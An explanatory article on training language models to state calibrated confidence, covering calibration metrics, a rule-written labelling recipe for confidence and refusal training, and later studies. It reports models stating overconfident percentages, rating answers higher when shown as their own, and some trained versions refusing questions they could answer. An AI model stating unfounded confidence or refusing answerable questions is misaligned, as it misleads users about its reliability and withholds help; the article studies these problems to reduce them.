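# Training language models to state their confidence with rule-written examples

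## What makes a model's stated confidence right or wrong?

Stated confidence, also called verbalized confidence, is the certainty a language model expresses in its reply, as a number ("90%") or a phrase ("fairly sure"). It is right when it matches how often the model's answers are correct, so nine in ten of the answers a model gives at "90%" should be correct. Many models that haven't been trained to meet this standard state confidence that is far off, usually too high.

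One remedy uses training examples that a simple program can write. The program asks the model questions with known answers, repeating each one many times. It counts how often the model gets each question right and writes that rate into sample replies as a sentence such as "I'm about 90% confident". Further training on these replies teaches the model to add similar sentences to its answers to new questions. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) tried an early form of this idea on OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*. They reported that it was the first model to state calibrated confidence in its own answers in plain language.

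### How a model writes a reply

A language model writes one token at a time, each a word or part of a word. At every step, the network processes the question and whatever it has written so far, and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A separate rule then picks one token, the program adds it to the text, and the network runs again.

Sampling draws a token at random according to those probabilities, so the same question about Australia's capital can produce "Canberra" on one try and "Sydney" on the next. Twenty tries give a fair estimate of how often the model gets it right. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt always gets the same reply. This makes an experiment easy to repeat, but it gives only one answer per question, which is either right or wrong.

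The probability the network assigns to each token depends on its parameters, which are billions of adjustable numbers (an "8B" model has eight billion). Developers first set these by training the network to predict the next token across a huge body of text, which produces a base model. They then train it further to answer as an assistant does, which is called instruction tuning. Much of instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer supplies prompts together with the replies the model should give, and training adjusts the parameters to make each token of the reply more probable given everything before it.

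If a training reply reads "Canberra. I'm about 90% confident", the model learns to write "90" the same way it learns to write "Canberra". It becomes more likely to write 90 after similar questions and answers. The procedure doesn't check whether 90% is a good estimate, so any accuracy in the number has to come from the rule that put it there.

Training a model to state its confidence is useful even though the network already computes a probability for every token. As Lin and colleagues explain, token probabilities apply to particular wordings, and the same claim can be worded in many ways. A model that almost always names Canberra as Australia's capital might start its reply with "Canberra", "The capital is" or "It's", and no single wording need get more than a third of the probability. Somebody could add up the variants for a one-word fact, but nobody can list them all for a complicated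 claim. Multiple-choice questions largely avoid the problem because each option has one letter, and on these questions the token probabilities of base models are fairly good measures of confidence. People reading a reply in a chat window, however, see only the text and not the token probabilities.

### Calibration and discrimination

Two properties make stated confidence useful. Calibration is how closely the stated confidence matches the percentage of answers given at that confidence that are correct. Discrimination is how well the stated confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. A model can have either property without the other.

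Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It states 90% confidence in 50 of its answers, and 40 of those are right. It states 60% confidence in the other 50, and 25 of those are right.

The most common measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts answers into groups, or bins, by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to bin size:

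$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total. The model was 80% correct where it stated 90%, and 50% correct where it stated 60%. Both gaps are 0.10, so the ECE is 0.10. The result can depend on how the answers are binned, and ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) note this weakness in their own figures in *ConfidenceBench*. If the model had got 25 right at 90% and 40 right at 60%, two bins would give an ECE of 0.30. One wide bin holding all 100 answers would still give 0.10, because the underconfidence at 60% would offset part of the overconfidence at 90%.

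The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

A correct answer at 90% adds 0.01 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.81. At 60% the amounts are 0.16 and 0.36. The total is 40 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.81 + 25 × 0.16 + 25 × 0.36 = 21.5, and dividing by the 100 answers gives a score of 0.215. Lower is better, and on average a forecaster gets the lowest score by stating the true probability. A perfectly calibrated model can still score above zero, because each question it has a 50% chance of getting right adds 0.25 to the sum even when it states 50%.

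AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. In the example, the 65 correct answers and 35 wrong ones make 2,275 pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 40 × 25 = 1,000 pairs, the two tie in 40 × 10 + 25 × 25 = 1,025, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in the remaining 250. AUROC is therefore (1,000 + 512.5) / 2,275, or about 0.66.

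If the model gives the same 100 answers but states 65% confidence for each, its ECE falls to zero, because 65% of the answers are correct. Its AUROC falls to 0.5, because every correct answer has the same stated confidence as every incorrect one. The model is now perfectly calibrated by the usual measure, but its confidence no longer helps a user decide which answers to check.

| What the model states | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
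|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for one half, 60% for the other | 0.10 | 0.215 | 0.66 |
| 65% for every answer | 0 | 0.228 | 0.50 |
| 80% for one half, 50% for the other | 0 | 0.205 | 0.66 |

The loss raises the Brier score only slightly, from 0.215 to 0.228. The last row lowers each of the original figures by ten points, which repairs calibration but leaves AUROC unchanged because the answers stay in the same order. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, proves that no strictly increasing correction changes AUROC. In an extreme case from that paper, Gemma3-1B, a very small Google model, got 25.5% of a set of school science questions right, about what guessing would achieve, with an ECE of 0.687. A formula fitted to 200 other questions reduced the ECE to 0.030. AUROC was 0.516 before the correction, so it was also 0.516 afterwards.

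A model can also have a low ECE without discrimination when no correction has been applied. On the same questions, Shen found that the larger Gemma3-12B answered 89.2% correctly and had an ECE of 0.068, but its AUROC was 0.509, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

### What untrained confidence looks like

Shen tested eleven open models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on two question sets. Every model's median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% on both sets. Larger models had lower ECE mainly because their accuracy rose toward their stated confidence, which hardly changed. Qwen2.5-0.5B answered 33.7% of the science questions correctly, with an ECE of 0.497, while Qwen2.5-14B answered 91.8% correctly, with an ECE of 0.023. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around popular misconceptions, the 14B model's accuracy was only 78.5% and its ECE was 0.129. A model may therefore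 be well calibrated on an easy test mainly because the test is easy.

*Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) measures this crowding at the top of the scale most directly. Seven models answered 524 trivia questions under greedy decoding, with a short instruction to add a confidence percentage from 0 to 100 after the answer. On average, 91.7% of the usable replies stated 95% or more, although the models got only 59% to 76% of the questions right. The least extreme model stated 95% or more in 72.4% of its replies. Two models gave more than 500 replies each without ever stating less than 50%. AUROC ranged from 0.527 to 0.683, so stated confidence did help a little in telling right answers from wrong ones, but in most models this depended on the few replies below the ceiling.

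That experiment used one bare prompt and one kind of question, and Cacioli limits the result to that combination of model, prompt and task. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. They sampled ten replies per mathematics problem from three open models that reason at length before answering. Fewer than 5% of the replies stated a confidence below 50%, and the wrong answers clustered at the same high values as the correct ones.

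A model can hold better information about its accuracy than its stated confidence shows, even when it states the same figure almost every time. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tested Gemma 3 4B on 1,000 further trivia questions. The model answered 57.2% correctly and stated the maximum confidence in 97.7% of its replies. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, while a measure of how widely the network spread its probability over the first token of the reply reached 0.701 on the same questions. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trace this gap between internal signal and stated confidence to separate internal directions for accuracy and stated confidence.

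Instruction tuning makes calibration worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models on multiple-choice exam questions. Measured by the probabilities of the answer letters, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average but also raised ECE by 0.131. Gemma 3 4B's ECE rose from 0.062 to 0.384. When the researchers asked for a percentage instead, all six tuned models were again worse calibrated than their base versions. Their ECE figures for stated percentages are much higher than those of studies that ask only about the chosen answer, because they asked about each of the four options, three of which were wrong. They also showed each model the same answer twice, once as its own earlier reply and once as the user's. The stated percentage averaged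 18 points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own.

### The largest models

Results for large commercial models are more mixed. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to fifteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some questions required exact calculation or spatial reasoning, some asked for a particular word in a well-known book, and a quarter were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 had a Brier score of 0.103 and an ECE of 0.069. It used the whole range of percentages, and it was more accurate when it stated higher confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and recent Google model, scored 0.367 and 0.344. Nearly all its stated confidences were either about 25% or between 80% and 100%.

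Picking an option at random and always stating 25% would give a Brier score of 0.1875 on such a test, and five of the fifteen models scored worse. The prompt defined 25 as a random guess, and many questions made a lack of knowledge obvious, so the models probably stated low confidence more often than they would on everyday questions.

Models become overconfident again on harder questions. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* is a public ranking on 2,500 expert-level questions, made with the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Its calibration error squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, averages them, and takes the root, so it tends to be somewhat higher than ECE. When the test first appeared, models scored below 10% with errors above 80 points. In late 2026 the leading model scored 54.8% with an error of 39. The second and third models had nearly the same accuracy, 46.5%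 and 46.4%, but errors of 20 and 51, so accuracy can't explain the difference. The choice of questions biases the results toward overconfidence, because contributors could submit only questions that several leading models had already answered incorrectly.

Two flagship models of 2026 differ in much the same way on office work. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) had models answer 41 questions about invented financial documents three times each. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 answers, averaging 98.5%, but only 82.9% were correct. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 stated at least 90% confidence in 97 answers, averaging 94.5%, and 94.8% of them were correct. Its confidence was less accurate between 80% and 89%, where 13 of 20 answers were correct. The test is small, and its automatic grader sometimes rejected correct answers in an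 unexpected format, so grading errors may explain part of the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence and its accuracy.

A model can also be poorly calibrated but discriminate usefully, the reverse of the Gemma3-12B case. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra pick open conjectures in geometric analysis and forecast its chance of settling each one. For the 87 conjectures that survived an audit, its average forecast was 61.7%, but it settled only nine (10.3%). The ECE was 0.513, and the Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% every time. Yet the AUROC was 0.714, and the model settled four of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 75% or more, compared with five of the other 70. A mathematician deciding where to use computing time would have done well to follow the ranking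 and ignore the percentages. The AUROC is a rough figure because there were only nine successes, and the list included no conjectures that the model had rated below 50%.

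## How is "I'm about 90% confident" trained into a model, and what does the training change?

The sentence "I'm about 90% confident" comes from *Alignment for Honesty*, in which Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) set out most of the method that later work follows. They mainly wanted to make a model refuse questions it can't answer while still answering the ones it can, and confidence sentences were one of several approaches they tried. They worked mainly with Llama 2 Chat 13B, an instruction-tuned model that Meta released that year. The model is long out of date, but researchers still use the labelling rule.

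### From ten samples to one training reply

Nobody can list what a language model knows, because developers rarely publish the text they trained it on, and the model may not have learned every fact in that text. Yang and colleagues therefore replaced the question of whether the model knows something with whether it answers correctly when asked, which a program can check.

The questions came from TriviaQA, a large collection of quiz questions with an answer key. For each question, the program drew ten answers at temperature 1, a setting that samples tokens with exactly the probabilities the network assigns them. It then checked the answers against the key. The fraction that were correct is the success rate, which the paper calls expected accuracy. A question counted as known if at least one of its ten answers was correct, a success rate of 0.1 or more. The training set held 8,000 questions,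 half known and half unknown.

The program then wrote the training replies. For an unknown question, it replaced the model's ten answers with a refusal reply, a fixed sentence in which the model apologizes and says it can't answer. For a known question, it picked one of the correct answers at random. In the simplest version of the method, that answer became the training reply unchanged.

Two other versions put a confidence sentence before the sampled answer, chosen according to the model's success rate. The number version has three sentence templates, ordered from least to most confident, and states the success rate as a percentage. The phrase version has six expressions, also ordered by confidence. In the paper's example, a model that correctly names the first American president nine times in ten is given a reply saying it is "about 90% confident" or, in the phrase version, "absolutely certain"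 that the answer is George Washington.

The table gives illustrative wording for the output in three invented cases. In the first, the model names Canberra as Australia's capital in nine of ten samples. In the second, it gives the right year for the Australian parliament's move to Canberra in three of ten. In the third, it never correctly names the runner-up in the 1912 competition to design the city.

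| Question | Correct samples | Refusals only | With a number | With a phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | 9 of 10 | Canberra. | I'm about 90% confident, and the answer is Canberra. | I'm absolutely certain that it's Canberra. |
| When did parliament move to Canberra? | 3 of 10 | In 1927. | I'm only about 30% confident, but I think it was 1927. | I'm not completely sure, but I think it was 1927. |
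| Who came second in the design competition? | 0 of 10 | I'm sorry, I can't answer that. | I'm sorry, I can't answer that. | I'm sorry, I can't answer that. |

In the first column, the replies to the Canberra and 1927 questions look alike, even though the model nearly always gets the Canberra question right and usually gets the 1927 question wrong. The number and phrase versions add that information to the replies.

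The reply in the middle row pairs a low confidence, 30%, with the right year because the program copies only correct samples into the training set. The model therefore never trains on a low percentage followed by a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues later found that limiting confidence training to correct replies weakens calibration.

The refusal and the confidence sentence begin differently, so the first few words determine whether the trained model answers or refuses. If it answers, it writes the percentage before the answer. The percentage is therefore question-level confidence, an estimate of how likely the model is to answer the question correctly, made before it has written an answer. The estimate is rough because ten samples allow only steps of ten points, and chance alone can change the number of correct samples by one or two.

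Another version, called Multisample, contains no confidence sentence. The program keeps all ten samples and replaces each wrong one with a refusal. The Canberra question then appears ten times in the training set, nine times with an answer and once with a refusal, while the 1927 question appears with three answers and seven refusals. The success rate is now the proportion of examples with an answer instead of a number in the text. This makes the training set ten times larger and the rule for answering stricter. A model that reproduced these proportions exactly, and always chose the more likely option, would refuse whenever it was right less than half the time, whereas the other versions teach it to answer if it was right even once in ten.

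### How the refusals are scored

Accuracy can't measure success here, because a model doesn't get more answers right by refusing questions it can't answer. Yang and colleagues instead compare each reply with the same model's reply before training.

Their over-conservativeness score is the share of questions the original model answered correctly that the trained model refuses. Lower is better. Their prudence score looks at the questions that the original model failed to answer correctly and the trained model still doesn't get right. It is the share of those that the trained model refuses, and higher is better. The honesty score averages the two after turning the first one round:

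$$\text{honesty} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl(\text{prudence} + (100 - \text{over-conservativeness})\bigr)$$

Suppose the original model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. After training, it refuses 7 of those 70, so its over-conservativeness is 10%. It refuses 15 of the other 30 and gets the remaining 15 wrong, so its prudence is 50%. Its honesty score is (50 + (100 − 10)) / 2 = 70.

An honesty score near 50 means that a model's refusals carry no information about which questions it can answer, however often it refuses. A model that never refuses scores 0 for both prudence and over-conservativeness, and one that refuses everything scores 100 for both, so each has an honesty score of 50.

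### What changed in Llama 2 Chat

On held-out TriviaQA questions, every version of the training moved the model well above 50.

| Llama 2 Chat 13B | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Honesty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0 | 0 | 50.0 | 73.7 |
| Untrained, prompt invites refusal | 33.8 | 12.5 | 60.6 | 64.7 |
| Trained, refusals only | 47.7 | 9.9 | 68.9 | 71.3 |
| Trained, with numbers | 61.1 | 12.4 | 74.4 | 69.8 |
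| Trained, with phrases | 58.9 | 10.7 | 74.1 | 73.3 |
| Trained, Multisample | 67.7 | 15.9 | 75.9 | 68.9 |

The second row is the fairer baseline because Yang and colleagues told their trained models in the prompt that they could say they didn't know. Adding the same statement to the untrained model's prompt raised its honesty score from 50.0 to 60.6. Training with refusals added about eight more points, and confidence sentences added more than five beyond that. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions, without refusals, left the score at 50.

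The comparison between the third row and the two below it matters most for stated confidence. These versions use the same questions, threshold and refusal reply, but differ in whether the known answers include a confidence sentence. With a percentage before those answers, the model refused 61% of the questions it would otherwise have got wrong, up from 48%. Refusals of questions it used to get right rose only from 9.9% to 12.4%. The percentages probably help by giving the model a graded target. To predict "30%" for one question and "90%" for another, it has to learn to distinguish less reliable answers from more reliable ones, which also helps it learn where refusals should begin.

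Multisample scored highest on honesty and refused most often, as expected from its stricter rule. Phrases may be the most practical choice, because they came within two points of Multisample on honesty and lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points from the untrained model, compared with 3.9 points for numbers. But results from one model and one test set are weak evidence that words are better than numbers in general.

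Training a model to hedge and refuse might also make it less useful for other tasks. To check this, Yang and colleagues had automatic judges rate replies to general requests that don't depend on recalling facts. The ratings hardly changed, which is only partly reassuring because the judges were language models.

### Questions from outside the training set

All of these questions resemble the ones in training. The refusals also transferred to Non-AmbigQA, a set of questions people typed into Google that each have one clear answer. Honesty there rose from about 50 to 60.6 with refusals only, 67.5 with numbers and 68.7 with phrases. The untrained model got only about half of these questions right, so there was more to refuse than on TriviaQA.

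Yang and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that the model had no way to answer, because they were about scientific papers published in 2023, after its training text ended. The original model always gave an answer. Training with refusals alone raised the share of refusals to 34%, while training with confidence stated in numbers raised it to 87%, and in phrases to 80%. The two confidence versions refused only about 4% to 5% of a set of easy questions that the original model had answered correctly, so they had not become reluctant to answer in general.

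The training did not transfer to multiple-choice questions. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, the phrase version scored 50.8 for honesty, practically no better than never refusing. After Yang and colleagues added 284 MMLU examples to the training data, the phrase version's score rose to 54.7 and Multisample's rose from 52.7 to 67.2. But Multisample then refused 45% of the questions the original model had got right, and its accuracy dropped to 33.7%.

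Guessing probably explains much of that pattern. A model that guesses at random on a four-option question will get at least one of ten samples right about 94% of the time. With a threshold of one in ten, the program would label nearly every such question as known and write hardly any refusals. Multisample replaces each wrong sample separately, so the same question would yield seven or eight refusals out of ten, which teaches the model to refuse far too often. The one-in-ten threshold makes sense for quiz questions, where lucky guesses are rare, but not for a test where a random guess is right 25% of the time.

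### Two limits on trained refusal

A question about a paper the model has never seen is, in a sense, easy to refuse, because the model has learned nothing that suggests an answer. Naming Sydney as the capital of Australia is a different kind of mistake, since the model has many real associations between the two that lead it to the wrong answer.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates errors that grow out of real associations from errors that don't, and reports that refusal training works much better on the second kind. In one set-up, the researchers trained a Llama model to refuse 1,000 questions where the wrong answer had no association behind it, and to keep its original answers for 1,000 facts it knew. The model then refused 82% of new questions of this kind, but only 33% of questions where the error grew out of real associations. The paper's explanation is that errors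 without associations look alike inside the network, so a model can learn one pattern for all of them, while the other errors look different for each subject.

The rule that writes the labels doesn't capture this difference. If the model says "Sydney" ten times out of ten, or gives ten different wrong names for the runner-up in a design competition, the success rate is zero and the question gets the same refusal reply. *From Sampling to Cognition* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) plotted the success rate of Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA against how widely its wrong answers scattered. Among the questions the model never got right, some had one wrong answer repeated consistently, and others had a spread of unrelated guesses. A reader would most want a refusal on the first kind, because the model gives no outward sign of doubt.

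The other limit is that Yang and colleagues invited refusals in the same way during training and testing, so their results don't show what happens when a user simply asks a question. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested this on another model. Half of the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the researchers removed the instruction from every test prompt, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. The model had learned to refuse only when the prompt invited it to. The paper recommends putting the instruction into the system prompt, the text that a developer places ahead of every conversation. That works when the developer controls the prompt, but the refusals still depend on the prompt as well as the training.

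### The unchecked percentages

All the results so far concern refusals and correct answers. Yang and colleagues did not study the calibration of the stated percentages, and none of their scores depends on it.

Changing every percentage written by the model trained with numbers to 90%, while leaving its answers and refusals alone, would not change its scores for prudence, over-conservativeness, honesty or accuracy. Expressing doubt without refusing also earns no credit. "I'm about 10% confident, but I think it's Sydney" counts as a wrong answer, just as it would at 100%, although the 10% version would do a reader much less harm.

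The gain from adding numbers is indirect evidence that the model learned something from them. It can't show whether answers given at "90%" were right nine times in ten, or even whether they were right more often than answers given at "60%". A model can use the percentages in training to get better at deciding when to refuse, and still state poorly calibrated percentages in its answers. The 2023 paper doesn't prove that a model can learn calibrated confidence from rule-written labels, because it didn't test this.

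### Later work that measured calibration

A closer test came two years later. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, used the same label with supervised fine-tuning and this time checked the numbers. They sampled $K = 10$ solutions to each problem in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems told as short stories, and computed the success rate for question $q$ as

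$$\hat{p}(q) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}\bigl[a^{(i)} = a^{\star}\bigr]$$

where $a^{(i)}$ is the answer in sample $i$, $a^{\star}$ is the correct one, and the bracket counts 1 when they match and 0 when they don't. The label is that rate as a percentage.

Their set-up differs from the 2023 recipe in two respects. The model first works through the problem and answers, then reads the question "How confident are you in your previous answer?", and only then writes its number. And the training covers only the tokens of the confidence statement, $T_c$ in the formula below, so no example tells the model how to reason or what to answer:

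$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t \in T_c} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, q)$$

There is no refusal reply either. A problem the model never solves gets the label 0.

Jang and colleagues trained two small models on GSM8K alone, then tested them on new GSM8K problems, the harder competition problems of MATH-500, and the school science questions of ARC-Challenge. Each cell shows the figure before and after training.

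| Test set | Model | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama 3.2 3B | 68.7 → 71.3 | 0.207 → 0.057 | 0.255 → 0.145 | 0.51 → 0.81 |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 67.9 → 69.6 | 0.193 → 0.055 | 0.292 → 0.229 | 0.50 → 0.68 |
| MATH-500 | Llama 3.2 3B | 41.2 → 56.6 | 0.473 → 0.178 | 0.480 → 0.306 | 0.50 → 0.63 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 55.0 → 56.4 | 0.379 → 0.259 | 0.298 → 0.263 | 0.60 → 0.60 |
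| ARC-Challenge | Llama 3.2 3B | 65.4 → 69.5 | 0.225 → 0.065 | 0.274 → 0.185 | 0.54 → 0.73 |
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 52.1 → 56.8 | 0.166 → 0.111 | 0.268 → 0.258 | 0.54 → 0.62 |

Before training, the Llama model's stated confidence was useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. After training, on the kind of problem it was trained on, its AUROC was 0.81 and its ECE had fallen by almost three quarters. This is evidence, missing from the 2023 paper, that a program that counts correct samples and writes the count into training replies can produce confidence that is fairly well calibrated and also separates right answers from wrong ones.

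The label improved all four results on unfamiliar tests, but less evenly than on GSM8K. On MATH-500, the Llama model's ECE was still three times as high as on GSM8K. The Qwen model's ECE on MATH-500 fell by about a third while its AUROC barely changed, so it had mostly learned to state lower confidence on right and wrong answers alike. Three of the four results still had Brier scores above 0.25, so stating 50% every time would have done better.

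The training also lengthened the Llama model's solutions to GSM8K problems, from 227 tokens to 289 on average. The increase was largest where its confidence was low, and in the lowest confidence group the solutions were nearly five times as long as the untrained model's. The model checked its own work in about 20% of its solutions, with phrases like "let me double-check", compared with under 1.5% before, though no training example had shown it how. The same parameters produce the reasoning and the confidence, so adjusting them for one can alter the other. Jang and colleagues think the model learned to take more care where it was unsure. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 41.2% to 56.6%, a surprisingly large gain for training that didn't target the answers. The program that made the training labels read answers from a marked field and accepted only exact matches. If the tests were scored the same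 way, tidier formatting could account for some of the gain.

As a control, Jang and colleagues repeated the Llama training with confidence labels assigned at random, so that the number had nothing to do with the problem. Training with the real labels had reduced ECE on GSM8K from 0.207 to 0.057. Random labels still reduced it to roughly 0.11, about two thirds of the same improvement. Jang and colleagues take the difference of about 0.05 between the two results as confirmation that accurate labels matter.

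A model trained on random labels can't learn which problems are hard, but it can learn to stop writing 100% every time. Confidence numbers near its overall accuracy are enough for a low ECE, and the comparison doesn't include AUROC, which would show whether the numbers still separated right answers from wrong ones. Solution length is more informative, because training on real labels added 62 tokens on average and training on random labels added only about 13. The extra care on hard problems therefore seems to depend on labels that reflect which problems are hard.

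Li and colleagues tested the success rate as a target on TriviaQA, which the 2023 paper also used, and CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's own replies instead of supplying replies to copy, so their result is evidence about the choice of label more than about supervised fine-tuning. The score was highest when the stated confidence equalled the success rate over ten samples. Averaged over the two datasets, Llama 3 8B's ECE fell from 0.265 to 0.102, but its AUROC rose only from 0.594 to 0.614. Mistral 7B's ECE fell from 0.273 to 0.148, and its AUROC rose more, from 0.610 to 0.702.

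A target that also accounts for the wrong answers gave better results. When some samples are correct, the program raises the target if the wrong answers differ from one another. With three correct answers and seven different wrong ones, the correct answer is the most frequent, and the target rises from 0.30 to about 0.45. If the seven wrong answers are all the same, the target stays at 0.30. With this target, Llama 3 8B reached an ECE of 0.075 and an AUROC of 0.642, and Mistral 7B reached 0.078 and 0.727.

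The same formula is harder to defend for questions where none of the ten sampled answers is correct. The target is 0 if the wrong answers are all different but 0.25 if they are all the same, because Li and colleagues want stated confidence to reflect how strongly the model holds a belief, true or false. For someone deciding whether to rely on the answer, training the model to state more confidence when it is consistently wrong is a step in the wrong direction. The overall figures still improved, probably because of the adjustment for questions the model sometimes gets right.

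All of these methods need a known answer for every training question, which is easy to get for trivia and school mathematics but hard to get for most things people ask. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) trains the model in two steps. The model first learns to express its consistency score, the share of its samples that agree with one another, on a very large set of questions, which requires no known answers. It then learns to correct this estimate on a small set of questions with known answers. With about 1,000 of these in the main experiment, it comes close to the result of training on more than 500,000. This suggests that the model mostly has to learn to express how much its own answers vary, and that it uses the known answers to learn how far to trust their agreement.

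## What number should each training example carry?

The success rate is the most direct number a program can write into a training reply. A program can also count how often the model's answers agree with one another, convert that count into a rate of correct answers, or record whether one answer was right. These options differ in how much computation and how many known answers they need, and in what "90%" means to the reader.

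### Confidence in a question and confidence in an answer

If a model names Canberra as Australia's capital in nine of ten samples and Sydney in the tenth, its success rate is 90%. Using that rate as the label gives question-level confidence, which is the same whichever answer the model gives. Answer-level confidence is the probability that a particular answer is correct, so it should be high for Canberra and near zero for Sydney. With a question-level label, the Sydney example would read "Sydney. I'm about 90% confident", which accurately reflects the model's success rate on the question but is badly misleading about whether Sydney is correct.

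Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, work out how the two are related. Let $\mu$ be the model's true success rate on a question, $C$ the outcome for one sampled answer (1 if correct, 0 if wrong), and $s$ a confidence that depends only on the question. On average over the model's answers,

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(s - C)^2\bigr] = (s - \mu)^2 + \mu(1 - \mu)$$

The left side is the ordinary Brier score, which compares confidence with the correctness of individual answers. The first term on the right compares confidence with the success rate. If the success rate is 0.6 and the model always states 60%, that term is zero, but the Brier score is still 0.24. A lower score requires answer-level confidence that is higher for right answers than for wrong ones, because question-level confidence is the same for both.

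The two targets differ widely in practice. Yang, Wu and colleagues found success rates anywhere from 0 to 1 among TriviaQA questions that the open model Olmo-3-7B had answered wrongly in a single sample. They also forecast the chance that at least one of several attempts at a mathematics problem would succeed. For Qwen3-8B, a forecast based on whether one answer was right had a mean squared error of 0.054 for a single attempt and 0.154 for 64 attempts. A small predictor trained on success rates had errors of 0.047 and 0.013.

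A service therefore needs question-level confidence to decide how many attempts to pay for or which model should answer a question, while someone reading a single answer in a chat needs answer-level confidence.

### Four kinds of label

Calculating the success rate requires an answer key and repeated sampling, with at least 80,000 answers sampled in the 2023 recipe. Lin and colleagues had earlier needed fewer separate labels because they gave the same label to every question in a group of similar tasks.

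The consistency score needs the samples but no answer key, and it measures only how strongly the model favours an answer. A model that gives the answer "Sydney" in all ten samples gets 100%, whether or not that answer is correct.

To compute a mapped score, the program first counts how often each answer appears among the samples. It then uses questions with known answers to find what share of answers with that frequency are correct. If answers that the model gives nine times in ten are right 70% of the time, the program labels them 70%.

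The rule that takes the least work grades one answer as right or wrong and writes no estimate. The averaging happens during training instead, and this works only with a suitable loss (the quantity that training reduces).

| Label | Known answers | Answers sampled per question | What "90%" means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | For every question | Usually 10 or more | The model gets this question right nine times in ten |
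| Consistency score | None | 2 to 20 | Nine in ten of the model's answers agree |
| Mapped score | For the questions used to fit the map | 100 | Answers the model repeats this often are right 90% of the time |
| Right or wrong, with a suitable loss | For every question | 1 | Answers that look like this one to the model are right 90% of the time |

The sample counts describe published experiments and aren't fixed requirements.

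### Agreement first, known answers second

*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* measures how well agreement among a model's answers works as a confidence label, and how much adding a few known answers helps. Its 567,647 training questions come from five collections of factual questions. For each question, the model gave one greedy answer and 20 random samples. A larger model judged which samples meant the same as the greedy answer, and the share that did is the consistency score.

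The researchers added a small output to the network that produces a confidence number from the question before the model answers. They trained this output and a small set of added parameters first on the consistency scores and then on success rates for 1,000 questions. The model never writes its confidence in words, so the experiment is better evidence about labels than about stated confidence.

For Qwen2.5-7B, the averages below cover new questions from the five training collections and questions from five other collections.

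| Source of the confidence | AUROC, same collections | AUROC, other collections | ECE, same collections | ECE, other collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among 20 samples, no training | 0.736 | 0.702 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Training on consistency scores only | 0.712 | 0.697 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Training on 1,000 success rates only | 0.734 | 0.773 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Consistency scores, then 1,000 success rates | 0.844 | 0.845 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

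The second row comes close to the first, so the network can learn to predict in one pass what would otherwise take 20 samples. But its predictions also have the same faults as agreement. On 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, agreement among samples had an AUROC of only 0.554, which suggests that the model often repeated the same wrong answer. Using the 1,000 success rates raised the trained model's AUROC on that dataset to 0.821. Using success rates for all 567,647 questions raised the overall average only from 0.844 to 0.865.

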